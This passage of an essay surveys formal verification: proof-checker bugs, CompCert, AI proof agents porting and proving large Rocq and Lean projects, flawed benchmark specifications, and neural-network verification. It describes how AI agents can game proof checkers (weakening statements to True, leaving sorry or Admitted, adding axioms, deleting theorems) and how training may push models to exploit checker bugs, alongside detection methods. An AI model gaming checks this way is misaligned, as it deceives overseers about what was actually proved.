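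Max and Thomas, who wrote *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, have bet $256 on whether these defences will hold. Max expects that within a year, a flawed AI-generated Lean proof will pass Comparator and withstand at least 48 hours of scrutiny by experienced Lean programmers. He points out that training AI models to get proofs accepted encourages them to look for bugs in the checker. Thomas also expects more bugs, but he thinks people will spot the trick in time, because they can inspect an exported proof safely in many ways and it is hard to make a fake look normal in all of them. For instance, writing Kumar's definition out as ordinary Lean code produces an error at once. Thomas worries more about a small trick hidden in millions of lines of AI-written proof.

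For people who want their own software to be correct, bugs in proof checkers have mattered very little. Lawrence Paulson, the original developer of Isabelle, wrote in a mailing-list thread with Schmalz that he had never seen a piece of work spoilt by one, but had seen many spoilt by unrealistic models or wrong axioms. He acknowledges in his Machine Logic post on the Collatz affair, *Why is it all in the kernel?*, that Isabelle has had such bugs too. To be misled by one, an honest author would have to hit it by accident and fail to notice that the theorem was false, but this protection disappears when whoever writes the proof only wants it to pass.

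### Verified code compared with ordinary code

The compiler study gives the best comparison because Yang and colleagues tested CompCert and its competitors in the same way. In the middle stages, where most optimization happens, they found bugs in every compiler except CompCert. GCC and LLVM are much larger and optimize more, so CompCert's simplicity may explain some of the difference. But the search for bugs in CompCert used six years of processor time, and I think the proof explains most of the difference.

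Evidence from distributed systems supports the same conclusion, though less strongly. The methods servers use to reach agreement are notoriously easy to get wrong, and Fonseca and colleagues found many such mistakes in the bug reports of mature, unverified systems. They found none in the three verified systems, although they looked for them specifically.

Jones (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, objects that this is the wrong comparison and wants to know which technique produces the most reliable software for the same resources. A team that spent as much on testing and review as the Verdi team spent on proofs might also have removed most of its bugs. The three studies don't settle this, because none compared projects with equal budgets.

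The counts also depend on where people looked. Fonseca and colleagues focused on specifications and the code around the proofs, and say they may have missed bugs elsewhere, such as in the operating system. Csmith's programs contained no floating-point numbers, strings or recursion, so the clean result for CompCert doesn't extend to those features. IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar were research prototypes, and a company that depended on one would presumably have tested the unproved parts more thoroughly.

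The number of bugs also doesn't measure the damage they can do. Nine of the 11 bugs in the unproved code of the distributed systems could make a server crash or hang, and people use such systems mainly to keep a service running when something fails. All 11 bugs were in Verdi and Chapar, whose teams had tried to prove only that their systems' answers are correct. IronFleet's developers had also tried to prove that their system keeps responding.

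## Proofs written by AI agents

For most of the history described so far, people had to write every proof. In 2025 and 2026, language models became good enough to take over much of this work. A proof agent is a language model that can read and edit files, run programs, and keep revising a proof until the proof checker accepts it. Such agents have found new proofs for every lemma in the core of a large Rocq library and have moved CompCert from Rocq to Lean.

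### How a proof agent works

The agent starts with a theorem that has a statement but no proof. It then works much as a person would:

1. It reads the file with the theorem and searches the project for definitions, useful lemmas and similar proofs.
2. It writes a complete proof into the file.
3. The proof assistant checks the file.
4. If a step fails, the agent receives the line number, the error message and the goal that was open at that point.
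5. It revises the proof and returns to step 3. The revision may be a single word, or a fresh start with a different induction.

Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, illustrate step 4 with the theorem "if P and Q, then Q and P". The agent has to prove Q, but by mistake it offers the proof of P. The message "proof failed" would be of little use. The agent instead learns which line failed and what the situation was:

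    HP : P
    HQ : Q
    ----------
    Q

The facts above the line are available, and the goal is below it. The agent replaces `HP` with `HQ`, and the proof goes through.

Language models often produce work that looks right and isn't. In ordinary code, somebody has to find the mistakes later, but a proof checker rejects a faulty proof at once. A failed attempt therefore wastes time and money but, barring the rare checker faults described earlier, adds no false theorem to the project. An agent that fails nine times out of ten is still useful if the tenth proof is valid.

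Agents can write proofs at lower cost when the proof checker gives them better feedback. When run from the command line, Rocq stops at the first error and doesn't show the open goal. *RAIN* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that inserts a query just before the failing step to display the goal. The agent then temporarily skips the failing branch so that Rocq continues and reports errors in later branches. These two additions cut the cost by about a quarter and raised the success rate of a single attempt from 87% to 91%.

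### Results on existing Rocq projects

Earlier systems learned from human proofs to predict one tactic at a time. The best known, ASTactic (2019), proved 12% of about 13,000 Rocq theorems.

Aria, a system by Kan and colleagues, gives each lemma to Claude Code, a general programming agent running Claude Opus 4.7, and allows up to 30 retries. It uses no special method for finding proofs. The main test was Iris, a Rocq library that extends separation logic to programs whose threads share memory. Proofs in Iris have to cover every order in which the threads might take their steps, and a single lemma can take an expert days.

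For each lemma, the group removed the human proof and kept the statement. The agent had no internet access and couldn't look at older versions of the files. Aria proved every lemma in all four of its test sets:

| Test set | Lemmas | Proved at the first attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Core of Iris | 4,257 | 79% |
| RustBelt, safety proofs for Rust's standard library | 217 | 73% |
| reglang, a library about regular languages | 318 | 76% |
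| Three files of Iris not yet ported to Lean | 72 | 90% |

An earlier system based on language models had proved only about one in eight of the reglang lemmas. The Iris run took 380 hours of model time, or a little over five minutes per lemma, and nobody intervened after it started. The hardest Iris lemma took 4.7 hours. The group paid a flat subscription, so there is no price per proof.

Iris has been public for about a decade, so the model may have seen its proofs during training. Kan and colleagues respond that the new proofs differ from the originals, except for trivial one-line proofs. The Lean files are a somewhat better test because nobody had proved those lemmas in Lean, although Rocq proofs of the same facts existed. Zhou and colleagues ran a cleaner test on Parcas, a Rocq project that first appeared online a month after the release of the model they used. With ten attempts per theorem,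 RAIN proved 98 of 100 randomly chosen theorems, and Claude Code with the same model proved 94.

Zhou and colleagues also measured prices, on 100 random theorems from a collection of open-source Rocq projects:

| Model | Agent | Proved in at least one of ten attempts | Success per attempt | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | RAIN | 94% | 90% | 1.4 cents |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | Claude Code | 93% | 86% | 2.8 cents |
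| GPT-5.4 | RAIN | 95% | 93% | 52 cents |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 96% | 95% | 62 cents |

The costs are averages over theorems that both agents in a pair could prove. The table also provides independent support for Kan and colleagues. Zhou and colleagues wanted to show the value of a specialized agent but found that general programming agents prove nearly as many theorems, or slightly more.

Long proofs are still harder. RAIN succeeded in 96% of its attempts when the human proof had at most 30 steps and in 52% when it had more, though only 11 of the 100 theorems had human proofs that long. Kan and colleagues noticed the same weakness in Kimi K2.6, an open model, which often failed when a proof needed more than about 50 lines. Claude Opus 4.7 completed proofs of more than 200 lines.

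For all these theorems, people had already chosen the definitions, found the right statements and divided each large result into lemmas of manageable size. In Chlipala's first compiler proof, the difficult step was finding the stronger statement, after which one line of automation was enough. The Iris results hint at how much the division into lemmas matters. Aria's success rate at the first attempt was 90% on the Lean port, which splits its material into 72 small lemmas, and 76% on the Rocq original, which has 49 larger ones.

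### A processor interpreter built and proved in half an hour

In *Trustworthy Software Project Generation*, Fang and Xiong (2026) gave an agent only an informal description and had it write the specification, the program and the proof. The task was to build an interpreter for 47 basic instructions of RISC-V, the instruction set used in the lightbulb. The description consisted of passages from the RISC-V manual.

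Using Claude Opus 4.7, the agent finished within 30 minutes and used about 21 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. It wrote 1,859 lines of Rocq, about half of them specifications and proofs. An extraction tool turned the functions into 2,848 lines of C++, and the agent added 88 unproved lines to handle input and output. No human reviewed the specifications, proofs or code.

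The specifications deserve a closer look. The instruction `jalr` jumps to an address computed from a register and a 12-bit offset, and saves the address to return to. With the names simplified, the agent's code and one of its specifications are:

    code:            next = clear_last_bit (register + extend offset)
    specification:   next = clear_last_bit (register + extend offset)

The agent also wrote `extend`, the function that turns the 12-bit offset into a full machine word. If `extend` wrongly turned negative offsets into large positive ones, the proof would still succeed, because the code and the specification would share the error. Chlipala's arithmetic compiler had the same weakness. The interpreter's specification also contains more informative properties, including that the new address is always even and that the instruction leaves memory and all other registers unchanged.

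Fang and Xiong rely on tests of the interpreter. It passed 265 tests, which the model had also written, and ran on random inputs for 12 hours without a crash or a hang. Random testing of this kind doesn't reveal an instruction that silently computes the wrong number. A proof that the interpreter agrees with a separate Rocq definition of RISC-V, like the one the lightbulb's compiler was proved against, would be much stronger evidence.

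Fang and Xiong repeated the task with Dafny, and the agent failed to finish in 30 minutes. When Dafny's solver timed out, it produced no useful diagnostic information, so the agent kept guessing at new conditions. But they ran each tool only once, which is too little to rank them.

### Moving CompCert from Rocq to Lean

*CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest of these projects. Between 11 August and 24 September 2026, one of the four researchers directed many agents that rebuilt the verified part of CompCert in Lean. The original now has about 149,000 lines of Rocq in 154 files. The agents ran in OpenAI's Codex, at first with GPT-5.6 Sol and from mid-September with GPT-6 Astra. Lean projects can't import Rocq theorems, and the group wanted CompCert to be available in Lean, where much of the recent AI work on proofs takes place.

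#### Dividing the work

Nearly every file in CompCert depends on others, so hundreds of agents can't simply take a file each. If one agent mistranslates the definition of memory, many others will build proofs on the mistake. The group therefore began with the riskiest choices and tested each one on a small scale.

One of these choices concerned programs that run forever. Such a program can produce an endless sequence of inputs and outputs, and Rocq has infinite data structures for this purpose. The version of Lean that the group used doesn't. The agents represented the sequence as a function that takes a position and returns the event at that position:

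    trace 0 = the first event
    trace 1 = the second event

Before anyone used this representation elsewhere, the agents proved in Lean that it supports CompCert's arguments about endless runs.

The group then divided the project into 166 units. Agents translated the definitions and the theorem statements but postponed most of the proofs, so that work on one unit didn't have to wait for the proofs in another. Next, different agents compared the translation with the Rocq original. In the first comparison, they found that 1,091 propositions had turned into `True`, which can be proved in one step. The project had appeared to compile without errors only because its main file didn't import any of the translated files.

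Eleven broad rounds of review and repair followed before the group finalized the statements and started on the proofs in earnest. Of the 4,908 items in the inventory, 170 were already proved. Agents working automatically proved another 4,267. The researcher then stopped the automatic run and directed separate sessions for the remaining 471.

| Phase | Dates in 2026 | Tokens, in billions |
|---|---|---|
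| Planning and testing risky choices | 11–17 August | 9.1 |
| Translating definitions and statements | 17–20 August | 2.2 |
| Reviewing and repairing them | 20 August–2 September | 49.0 |
| Automatic proof | 2–21 September | 22.1 |
| Guided proof | 21–22 September | 0.7 |
| Assembling a working compiler | 22–24 September | 0.4 |

Checking that the statements were right used more than twice as many tokens as proving them. A few mistakes still reached the proof stage. In one, the translated function for converting single-precision numbers to double precision handled 1 incorrectly, so converting the result to an integer gave 0. The agents couldn't prove the theorems about this conversion, so they proved in Lean that the theorems were false. This showed that the definition was wrong, and they repaired it.

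#### What the theorem covers

The final theorem is the same as Leroy's, but for a different processor. The proof covers compilation from parsed and type-checked C code to x86-64 assembly. It does not cover parsing, type checking, or the printing and assembling of the output.

Lean's proof checker replaces Rocq's in the trusted base, and Lean's compiler replaces extraction. The port still uses CompCert's parser, which is written in OCaml, and needs additional unproved code to connect it to Lean. The group searched all 75,348 declarations in the project and found no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.

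#### Is it still CompCert?

The theorem relates the Lean compiler to the Lean definitions of C and assembly. Nobody has proved that these definitions agree with the Rocq originals, so the group collected other evidence.

The two compilers should produce the same intermediate code, because they consist of the same passes. The group compiled 18,807 programs with both, with optimization turned on, and the code was identical after each of the nine stages they compared. To check that the comparison could detect errors, they damaged several passes of the Lean compiler, one at a time, and the comparison detected each one. They also ran 202 functions from the specification on 37 million inputs and got the same results in both versions. Of about 22,000 tests of finished programs, 37 gave different results. The group traced all of them to undefined behaviour or to mixing in code compiled by GCC, which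 passes some data between functions differently.

These tests run the compiler but not the definition of C as a whole. Suppose the translated definition wrongly treated every program with a `switch` statement as undefined. The theorem would then guarantee nothing about such programs, but the compiler would still pass every test. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this gap. Only the comparison with the Rocq source addresses it, and that review was incomplete. In the last round, 25 of the 166 units had no accepted review, and the researcher waived the final checks that the group had planned. It would now be more useful for someone who knows CompCert well to read the Lean definition of C carefully than to run another million tests.

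#### The human share

The researcher sent the agents 1,071 substantive messages over the six weeks. Of these, 951 were for assigning or organizing work, 117 were technical questions, discussions or approvals, and only three contained a technical proposal. An agent corrected one of the three proposals. Agents did the first sorting of the messages and the researcher settled the rules, so the exact shares are a little uncertain. The group didn't record working hours or report the price of the 83.5 billion tokens, most of which were repeated input, which providers usually charge less for.

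The six weeks that the port took can't be compared directly with the three person-years that the first CompCert took, because Leroy and his colleagues had to invent the intermediate languages, simulation relations and invariants, which the agents could read in the Rocq files. The port does show that a project can now move an existing proof to another proof assistant.

It also offers some evidence that changing verified software is starting to take less work. The group gave GPT-6 Astra 24 hours with each of the Lean and Rocq versions of CompCert and asked it to make the compiled programs faster while keeping the theorem. In Lean, it added three verified optimizations, including loop unrolling, which copies the body of a loop so that later passes can optimize several iterations together. By comparison, the seL4 team had needed five person-months to verify a single fast path. Programs compiled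 with the improved Lean version took 11.7% less time to run than those from the original CompCert, compared with 2.3% less for the improved Rocq version. This is weak evidence of a difference between Lean and Rocq, because Astra had only one run in each and the Lean version was already slightly ahead at the start. The improved Lean compiler also takes about twice as long as the original to compile a program.

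### Accepted proofs that are worthless

An agent that may edit a whole project can satisfy the proof checker without proving what anyone wanted. For a theorem that a sorting function puts its output in order, it could do any of the following:

| What the agent does | Why the file still compiles | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces the statement with `True` or an easier theorem | The proof of the new statement is valid | Compare the statement with the original |
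| Leaves the proof unfinished and marks it `Admitted` in Rocq or `sorry` in Lean | Both systems allow gaps in unfinished work | Search for these commands |
| Adds an axiom that sorting always works | The theorem follows from the axiom in one step | List the axioms that the proof uses |
| Deletes the theorem | Nothing is left to check | Look for every theorem on the original list |

An agent can do all this without intending to deceive. If it is told to make the errors disappear, it may find that deleting a theorem does so. Aria and RAIN both check for such shortcuts automatically before they count a theorem as proved. These checks are reliable as long as somebody has fixed the correct statement in advance, but they can't catch a mistake in the statement itself.

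### Half of a benchmark's specifications were wrong

CLEVER is a set of 161 small programming tasks in Lean, each with an English description and a specification written by people. An agent first writes its own specification from the description and proves it equivalent to the human one. It then writes a program and proves that the program meets the human specification. In the original evaluation, the best systems completed one of the 161 tasks.

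Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) repeated the evaluation in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* with three newer agents, based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. The agents kept reporting that the human-written specifications were wrong. The researchers concluded that 80 of the 161 specifications contained errors, and CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted every finding.

A simplified example shows one of the most common mistakes. Suppose the task is to find the largest number in a list. An empty list has no largest number, so the specification should make an exception for it:

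    wrong:   the list is not empty,  and  the output is its largest number
    right:   if the list is not empty,  then  the output is its largest number

No program can satisfy the wrong version for every list, because the condition is false for the empty list whatever the program returns. Fifteen of CLEVER's specifications had this error, with an "and" where they needed an "if".

Now suppose an agent misreads the task and specifies the smallest number, with the same "and". CLEVER's equivalence theorem has this form:

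    for every program,
      it meets specification 1 on all inputs
      exactly when it meets specification 2 on all inputs

No program meets either specification on all inputs, so the theorem is true, and Lean would accept a proof that asking for the largest number is equivalent to asking for the smallest. Claude proved two such vacuous equivalences in the real benchmark. Comparing the specifications on each input separately would expose the error in the example, since for the list 1, 2 the output 2 meets only the specification that asks for the largest number. Another remedy is to require a program that provably meets each specification.

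A specification that is too weak is harder to notice, because the proof succeeds. Claude proved 104 programs correct against the human-written specifications, but 34 of those proofs used a flawed specification. The share was also close to a third for the other two agents. In each case the checker correctly accepted the proof, but the theorem didn't match the English description.

Another 13 tasks failed because the description allowed several sensible readings, often for inputs outside the expected range, and no agent's reading matched the human one. Two more tasks failed because each required settling an open problem in mathematics. One of these tasks involved the Collatz sequence.

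The agents did much better when they worked from their own specifications. Claude produced an acceptable specification and a proved program for 151 of the 157 tasks that were possible. This figure is less certain than the count of human errors because the agents judged whether a specification was acceptable, although the researchers inspected Claude's work.

### Who checks the specifications?

In his 2025 essay, Kleppmann predicted that AI would make proofs cheap enough to bring formal verification into the mainstream. Results from 2026 support his prediction about cost, since an agent can often prove a theorem for a few cents when good statements and lemmas exist.

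Kleppmann also expected the difficulty to move from proofs to specifications. He counted this as progress, since writing a specification takes far less work than writing a proof by hand. CLEVER gives good reason to doubt this optimism. Its tasks are single functions, and the people who wrote its specifications set out to make them correct but got half of them wrong. A file system or a C compiler needs a specification of thousands of lines. If agents can produce such specifications in an hour, the person who has to read them becomes the slowest part of the process, and quite possibly the least reliable. The RISC-V interpreter had no human reviewer, and in the CompCert port a human expert cut the last review short.

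Some software suffers less from this problem. The specification of Fiat Cryptography is a few lines of arithmetic, and one careful definition of C can serve every C program. Agents can also help review specifications. In CLEVER, Claude's results pointed to a flaw in 81 tasks, and at least one of the other two models independently flagged the human specification in 77 of them. Random testing of the same specifications, in an earlier project that Sosso and colleagues cite, had flagged only 18. But a reviewing agent can only compare a specification with what somebody wrote down, and the 13 ambiguous tasks show that even a short description may not make the intention clear.

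The teams behind these results work at universities and research institutes, not at the companies that sell the models, although most of them tested agents they had built themselves. Outsiders can rerun published proofs, so a claim to have a proof is easier to check than most claims about AI. The companies have so far concentrated on mathematics. Wang and colleagues mention OpenAI's release of more than 700 mathematical manuscripts in October 2026, many with formal proofs. The Ethereum Foundation, which helped fund the CLEVER audit, supports a blockchain on which a bug in a short program can cost users a great deal of money. Because such programs are short and their bugs can be so expensive, they are likelier early candidates for machine-written proofs than an ordinary business application whose owners have never written down exactly what it should do.

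## Verifying neural networks and the code that runs them

People train neural networks for tasks whose rules they can't write down, such as recognizing a cat in a photo, so a specification is even harder to get than for ordinary software. A network is a long calculation done in layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to each sum. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a large set of examples, and the weights then stay fixed.

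When someone says that a neural network is "verified", they may mean any of three things:

- The code computes the network as defined. If the definition multiplies two tables of numbers, the machine does so correctly.
- The trained network has a stated property. For example, its answer stays the same when each colour value in a certain photo changes slightly.
- The network is safe.

Researchers have written formal specifications for the first two claims and proved many theorems of both kinds. Nobody has a formal specification for the third.

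### A verified compiler for tensor programs

Neural networks compute with tensors, which are arrays of numbers with any number of dimensions. The speed of these calculations depends heavily on the order in which a program visits the numbers, because a processor reads recently used memory much faster than the rest. Many programmers therefore use Halide, a language in which they write a calculation once and add separate instructions for optimizing it. Adobe Photoshop and YouTube use code from Halide, but its users have to trust that its compiler is correct.

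Liu, Bernstein, Chlipala and a colleague (2022), in *Verified Tensor-Program Optimization Via High-Level Scheduling Rewrites*, removed much of the need for this trust. They defined their language, ATL, inside Rocq, and every optimization is an equation with a proof. A user improves a program by applying these equations one at a time, and Rocq shows the new program after each step. Anyone can add an equation by proving it.

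Multiplying a table m by a list v is a typical step in a network. In ATL it looks roughly like this:

    for each i below N:   the sum, over all j below M, of  m[i][j] × v[j]

ATL's compiler turns it into two nested loops in C, which do the following:

    for each row i from 0 to N − 1:
      for each column j from 0 to M − 1:
        add  m[i × M + j] × v[j]  to  out[i]

Suppose we want to process the rows in blocks of 32, a common optimization called tiling. We use this theorem:

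    if k is positive and the length of t is a multiple of k,
    then  flatten (split k t) = t

It says that cutting a list into pieces of length k and joining them again changes nothing. We wrap the whole program in `flatten (split 32 ...)` and then replace `split` with its definition, which turns the outer loop into two loops. We leave `flatten` in place, and it tells the compiler to store the results as one long list:

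    for each block b from 0 to N / 32 − 1:
      for each row r from 0 to 31 within the block:
        i = b × 32 + r
        for each column j from 0 to M − 1:
          add  m[i × M + j] × v[j]  to  out[i]

With 100 rows, this code would process 96 and skip the last four, because C rounds 100 / 32 down to 3. The theorem rules out this mistake by requiring the length to be a multiple of 32. For other lengths, ATL has another proved equation, which rounds the number of blocks up and cuts off the surplus.

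On a small set of examples, the generated C ran about as fast as Halide's. ATL can also express some optimizations that Halide can't, such as rearranging an image so that a common type of network layer can be computed as a matrix multiplication.

The 2022 proofs covered the equations but not the translation to C. ATL and C differ, for example, on reads past the end of an array, which return a harmless default in ATL but are undefined in C. In *A Verified Compiler for a Functional Tensor Language*, Liu, Bernstein and colleagues (2024) added a type system that makes explicit the safety conditions, such as staying within array bounds, and proved the translation correct for every program that passes the type checker.

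### Skipping the zeros

In many tensors most of the numbers are zero, and a program can save time by storing only the others. Liu, Bernstein and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanized Algebra of Verified Data Structures for Optimizing Sparse Tensor Programs*, extended ATL to such formats. One of the most common works like this:

    2 0 0 8 0        values:      2 8 1 3 7 5
    0 0 1 0 0        columns:     0 3 2 1 3 4
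    0 3 0 0 0        row starts:  0 2 3 4 6
    0 0 0 7 5

Column numbers start at 0. The row starts show that the first row has the values at positions 0 and 1, the second row has the value at position 2, and so on. Multiplying this table by a list takes six multiplications instead of 20.

The proof follows the same pattern as tiling, with a different equation:

    decompress (compress m) = m

The user inserts this into an ordinary program and replaces `decompress` with its definition, which leaves a loop over only the stored values. The group proved the equation once for all formats built from a few verified parts, so a new combination of parts needs no new proof. The resulting code was about as fast as code from TACO, an established compiler for such tensors. It can read compressed tensors but not produce them, and the translation of loops that iterate over several compressed tensors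 at once has not yet been proved correct.

### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

ATL's theorems are about real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which keep only a limited number of digits. In the usual 32-bit format, there is no number between 16,777,216 and 16,777,218, so adding 1 to the first has no effect:

    (16,777,216 + 1) + 1   gives   16,777,216
    16,777,216 + (1 + 1)   gives   16,777,218

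An optimization that regroups a sum is therefore valid in the proof but can change the program's output. The difference is usually tiny, and programmers of neural networks routinely accept such differences. It matters more when the goal is to prove that an output stays below a limit and the output comes very close to it.

ATL's users also have to trust the C compiler, which decides how to spread the work over a processor's parallel units. Other researchers have started from compilers already in use. According to *Axon* (2026), the TensorRight framework uses an automatic solver to check the optimization rules of XLA, a machine-learning compiler, for tensors of any size.

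Training needs correct code too. In 2017, Daniel Selsam, Percy Liang and David Dill built Certigrad, a training system in Lean, and proved that it computes the right gradients, the numbers used to adjust each weight. That theorem also assumed real numbers. TorchLean, a recent project in Lean, has a similar theorem for a wider range of networks. But even with correct code, a network may learn to mistake stop signs for speed limit signs, and a verified compiler will preserve that mistake.

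### Bounding the output of a trained network

To prove something about what a network has learned, we have to work with its actual weights. Most verified networks use the function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with 0. Here is a very small network with two inputs:

    y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1)

Suppose x1 lies between 0 and 1, x2 lies between 0.2 and 0.4, and we want to prove that y is never more than 1.

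The simplest method is to compute a range for every intermediate result, as Fiat Cryptography does for its variables:

    x1 − x2         from −0.4 to 0.8
    ReLU(x1 − x2)   from 0 to 0.8
    x2 − x1         from −0.8 to 0.4
    ReLU(x2 − x1)   from 0 to 0.4
    y               from 0 to 1.2

This is called interval bound propagation. The bound of 1.2 is valid, but too high to prove the property. Reaching 1.2 would require x1 to be 1 in the first term and 0 in the second. The method doesn't account for both terms using the same x1.

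We can do better by splitting the problem into two cases:

    if x1 ≥ x2:   y = x1 − x2,  which is at most 1 − 0.2 = 0.8
    if x1 < x2:   y = x2 − x1,  which is at most 0.4 − 0 = 0.4

So y is at most 0.8, which proves the property. This bound can't be improved, because the inputs 1 and 0.2 give exactly 0.8. The same inputs would be a counterexample to the claim that y is at most 0.7.

The best tools use a more precise kind of bound before they split anything. They replace each ReLU with a straight line that lies above it, and another that lies below. Write d for x1 − x2, which lies between −0.4 and 0.8. Over this range:

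    ReLU(d)    ≤  2/3 × (d + 0.4)
    ReLU(−d)   ≤  1/3 × (0.8 − d)
    y          ≤  (d + 1.6) / 3   ≤   0.8

The lines are written in terms of d, so when we add them, the two terms partly cancel. In this example, they give the exact answer without any splitting. In a network with many layers, the gaps between the lines and the real functions add up, so the final bound is often too loose.

A tool then chooses one ReLU, splits the problem into the case where its input is positive and the case where it is negative, and computes new bounds for each. It drops each case where the bounds prove the property and splits the others again. This method is called branch and bound.

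Each split can double the number of cases. A network with 30 ReLUs has up to about a billion, and one with 300 has up to 2^300, roughly a 2 followed by 90 zeros. In practice many ReLUs never need splitting, because the bounds show that their inputs are always positive or always negative. This happens more often when the ranges for the network's inputs are small. But nobody knows a method that avoids exponential growth for all networks, and there is good reason to think none exists. One can translate any formula that SAT solvers handle into a small ReLU network that can produce a certain output exactly when some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies the formula. A fast method for all networks would therefore also solve all such formulas quickly, which computer scientists have failed to do for half a century.

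### The largest networks so far

Researchers have compared their tools in a yearly competition since 2020. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report eight teams and 25 sets of problems. A year later there were 13 tools and 30 sets, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. These are some of the networks in the 2026 competition:

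| Network | Weights | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Controller for a simulated quadrotor drone | 275 | The drone stays stable within a certain region |
| Collision warnings for aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | The turn advice meets given conditions for given flight situations |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The label of a photo stays the same if each colour value changes by up to 1/255 |
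| Remaining life of an aircraft part | 60,000–262,000 | The estimate stays within a given range for given sensor readings |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same if some or all pixels change slightly |

The main part of the competition had 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, producing 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Most problems had a time limit of a few minutes or less. The limit for the ACAS Xu problems was just under two minutes, whereas the first tools to attempt them needed between seconds and days.

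VGG-16's 138 million weights make the tools look more capable than they are. The design dates from 2014, and the competition had only 18 problems about it. Some of these let just one pixel change, so most of the network's calculation hardly varies. The transformers better show how far the tools are from handling current AI systems, since language models are transformers too. Those in the competition have two or three layers and classify only about 60% of the photos correctly. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has about two million times as many weights.

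Making a network easier to verify also lowers its accuracy. For one set of problems, a researcher trained image classifiers to be easy to verify. The best-verified one labelled 84% of the test photos correctly, and for 66% of the photos, α,β-CROWN could prove that the label was right and would stay right if every colour value changed by up to 2/255. With changes of up to 8/255, which are still hard to see, a similar network had 57% accuracy, and the tool could prove the result for only 35% of the photos.

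### Certificates for solver results

These tools are large programs, and some of them give wrong answers. Ladner and colleagues counted one incorrect result or missing counterexample for the winner, 94 for the tool in fourth place, and 955 for the tool in last place, which had a bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. Vibecheck, the tool in second place, had none, although two researchers had built it in two months by letting Claude Code write the program.

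Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a claim that no counterexample exists is harder to check. To test such claims, the organizers rely partly on disagreement between tools and on problems whose answers they know in advance because they built the problems from logical formulas. They would eventually like every tool to supply a proof.

For our small network, such a proof, or certificate, could consist of the two lines that bound ReLU(d) and ReLU(−d) from above. A checker confirms that neither line is below its function at either end of the range, which is enough because ReLU never bends downwards, and then adds the lines. As with CompCert's register allocation, it doesn't matter how the unproved search found its result. If the tool split the problem, the certificate also has to list the cases and show that they cover everything, so it can become very long.

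*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) lets a user define a network in Lean with commands that resemble those of PyTorch, the most common system for building networks. An outside solver such as α,β-CROWN searches for bounds, and Lean checks the solver's certificate against that definition. Like Chlipala's compiler, TorchLean uses dependent types. Each tensor's type includes its size, so the type checker rejects a network that combines tensors of incompatible sizes.

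Programmers normally export a trained network to another format before verifying it. The two versions may differ in small ways, such as how they pad the edges of an image, so a certificate for the exported version may not hold for the one that runs. TorchLean addresses this problem by using the same definition of the network for running, training and verifying.

It also models 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, because most solvers reason about real numbers. This matters in the competition, where a tool may report a counterexample that falls short of violating the property by at most 0.0001 when the organizers run the network on it. Rounding errors could explain that gap. The organizers give full points for such a result but don't count it against another tool that claims to have proved the property, so both can get full points for the same problem.

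TorchLean's fast code for graphics processors has no proof. George and colleagues treat it as an outside component that users have to trust. A complete chain of proof would need something like ATL's compiler to connect the definition to the code that runs, but so far the two projects use different proof assistants and languages.

### Proving how accurate a transformer is

Almost all the properties so far concern small changes to one input, or a network with only a few inputs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues instead wanted to prove how often a network is right over all its possible inputs. Jason Gross, who had built the rewriting engine for Fiat Cryptography as Chlipala's student, led the project.

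The group trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average they were right for 99.92% of inputs. A theorem about one of them has this form:

    the share of all inputs for which the network gives the right answer
    is at least b

Each proof consists of a program that computes b from the network's weights and an argument that, for any weights, the program never returns more than the true share. The group wrote out this argument as ordinary mathematics. A longer run makes a longer proof, so the group measured the proof's length by counting the program's arithmetic operations.

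The simplest such program runs the network on all 64^4 inputs, about 17 million. It gives the exact share, but adding a fifth number would mean 64 times as many inputs. A shorter proof has to rely on how the network works.

#### How the network finds the largest number

The group worked this out by examining the transformer's weights, an approach known as mechanistic interpretability. The transformer takes a weighted average of its four inputs and reads the answer from the result. Each number's share of the average is about 3.4 times that of a number smaller by 1, so the largest usually dominates. The difficult inputs are those such as 49, 49, 50, 49, where the three smaller numbers together get almost as large a share as the largest.

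Because the network averages, its result for the input 20, 50, 30, 10 lies between its results for simpler inputs, such as 20, 50, 20, 10 and 30, 50, 30, 10. If it outputs 50 for all the relevant simpler inputs, it also outputs 50 here. The program therefore needs to check only inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. The last number matters separately because the network gives its output at that position. The order of the others hardly affects the output, so the program assumes the worst order instead of trying them all. This leaves at most a few hundred thousand cases.

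An even shorter proof also groups together all numbers well below the largest and assumes the worst case among them. This works because such numbers get almost no weight in the average.

| Method | Operations | Proved accuracy, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
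| Also group the small numbers together | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without the trick described below | about 2 million | 34.9% |

The second method shortens the proof by a factor of about four million and loses less than five percentage points. The third shortens it by another factor of 16 but loses another 25 points.

The trick in the last two rows fixes a weakness that interval bounds also have. To save time, the program finds the worst case for two parts of the calculation separately, although both depend on the same number. It may then use 3 for this number in one part and 60 in the other. If the second part depends mostly on the shared number, the program can move that part's average effect into the first part and treat only a small remainder separately. This doubled the proved accuracy with almost no extra computation.

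#### Small errors that add up

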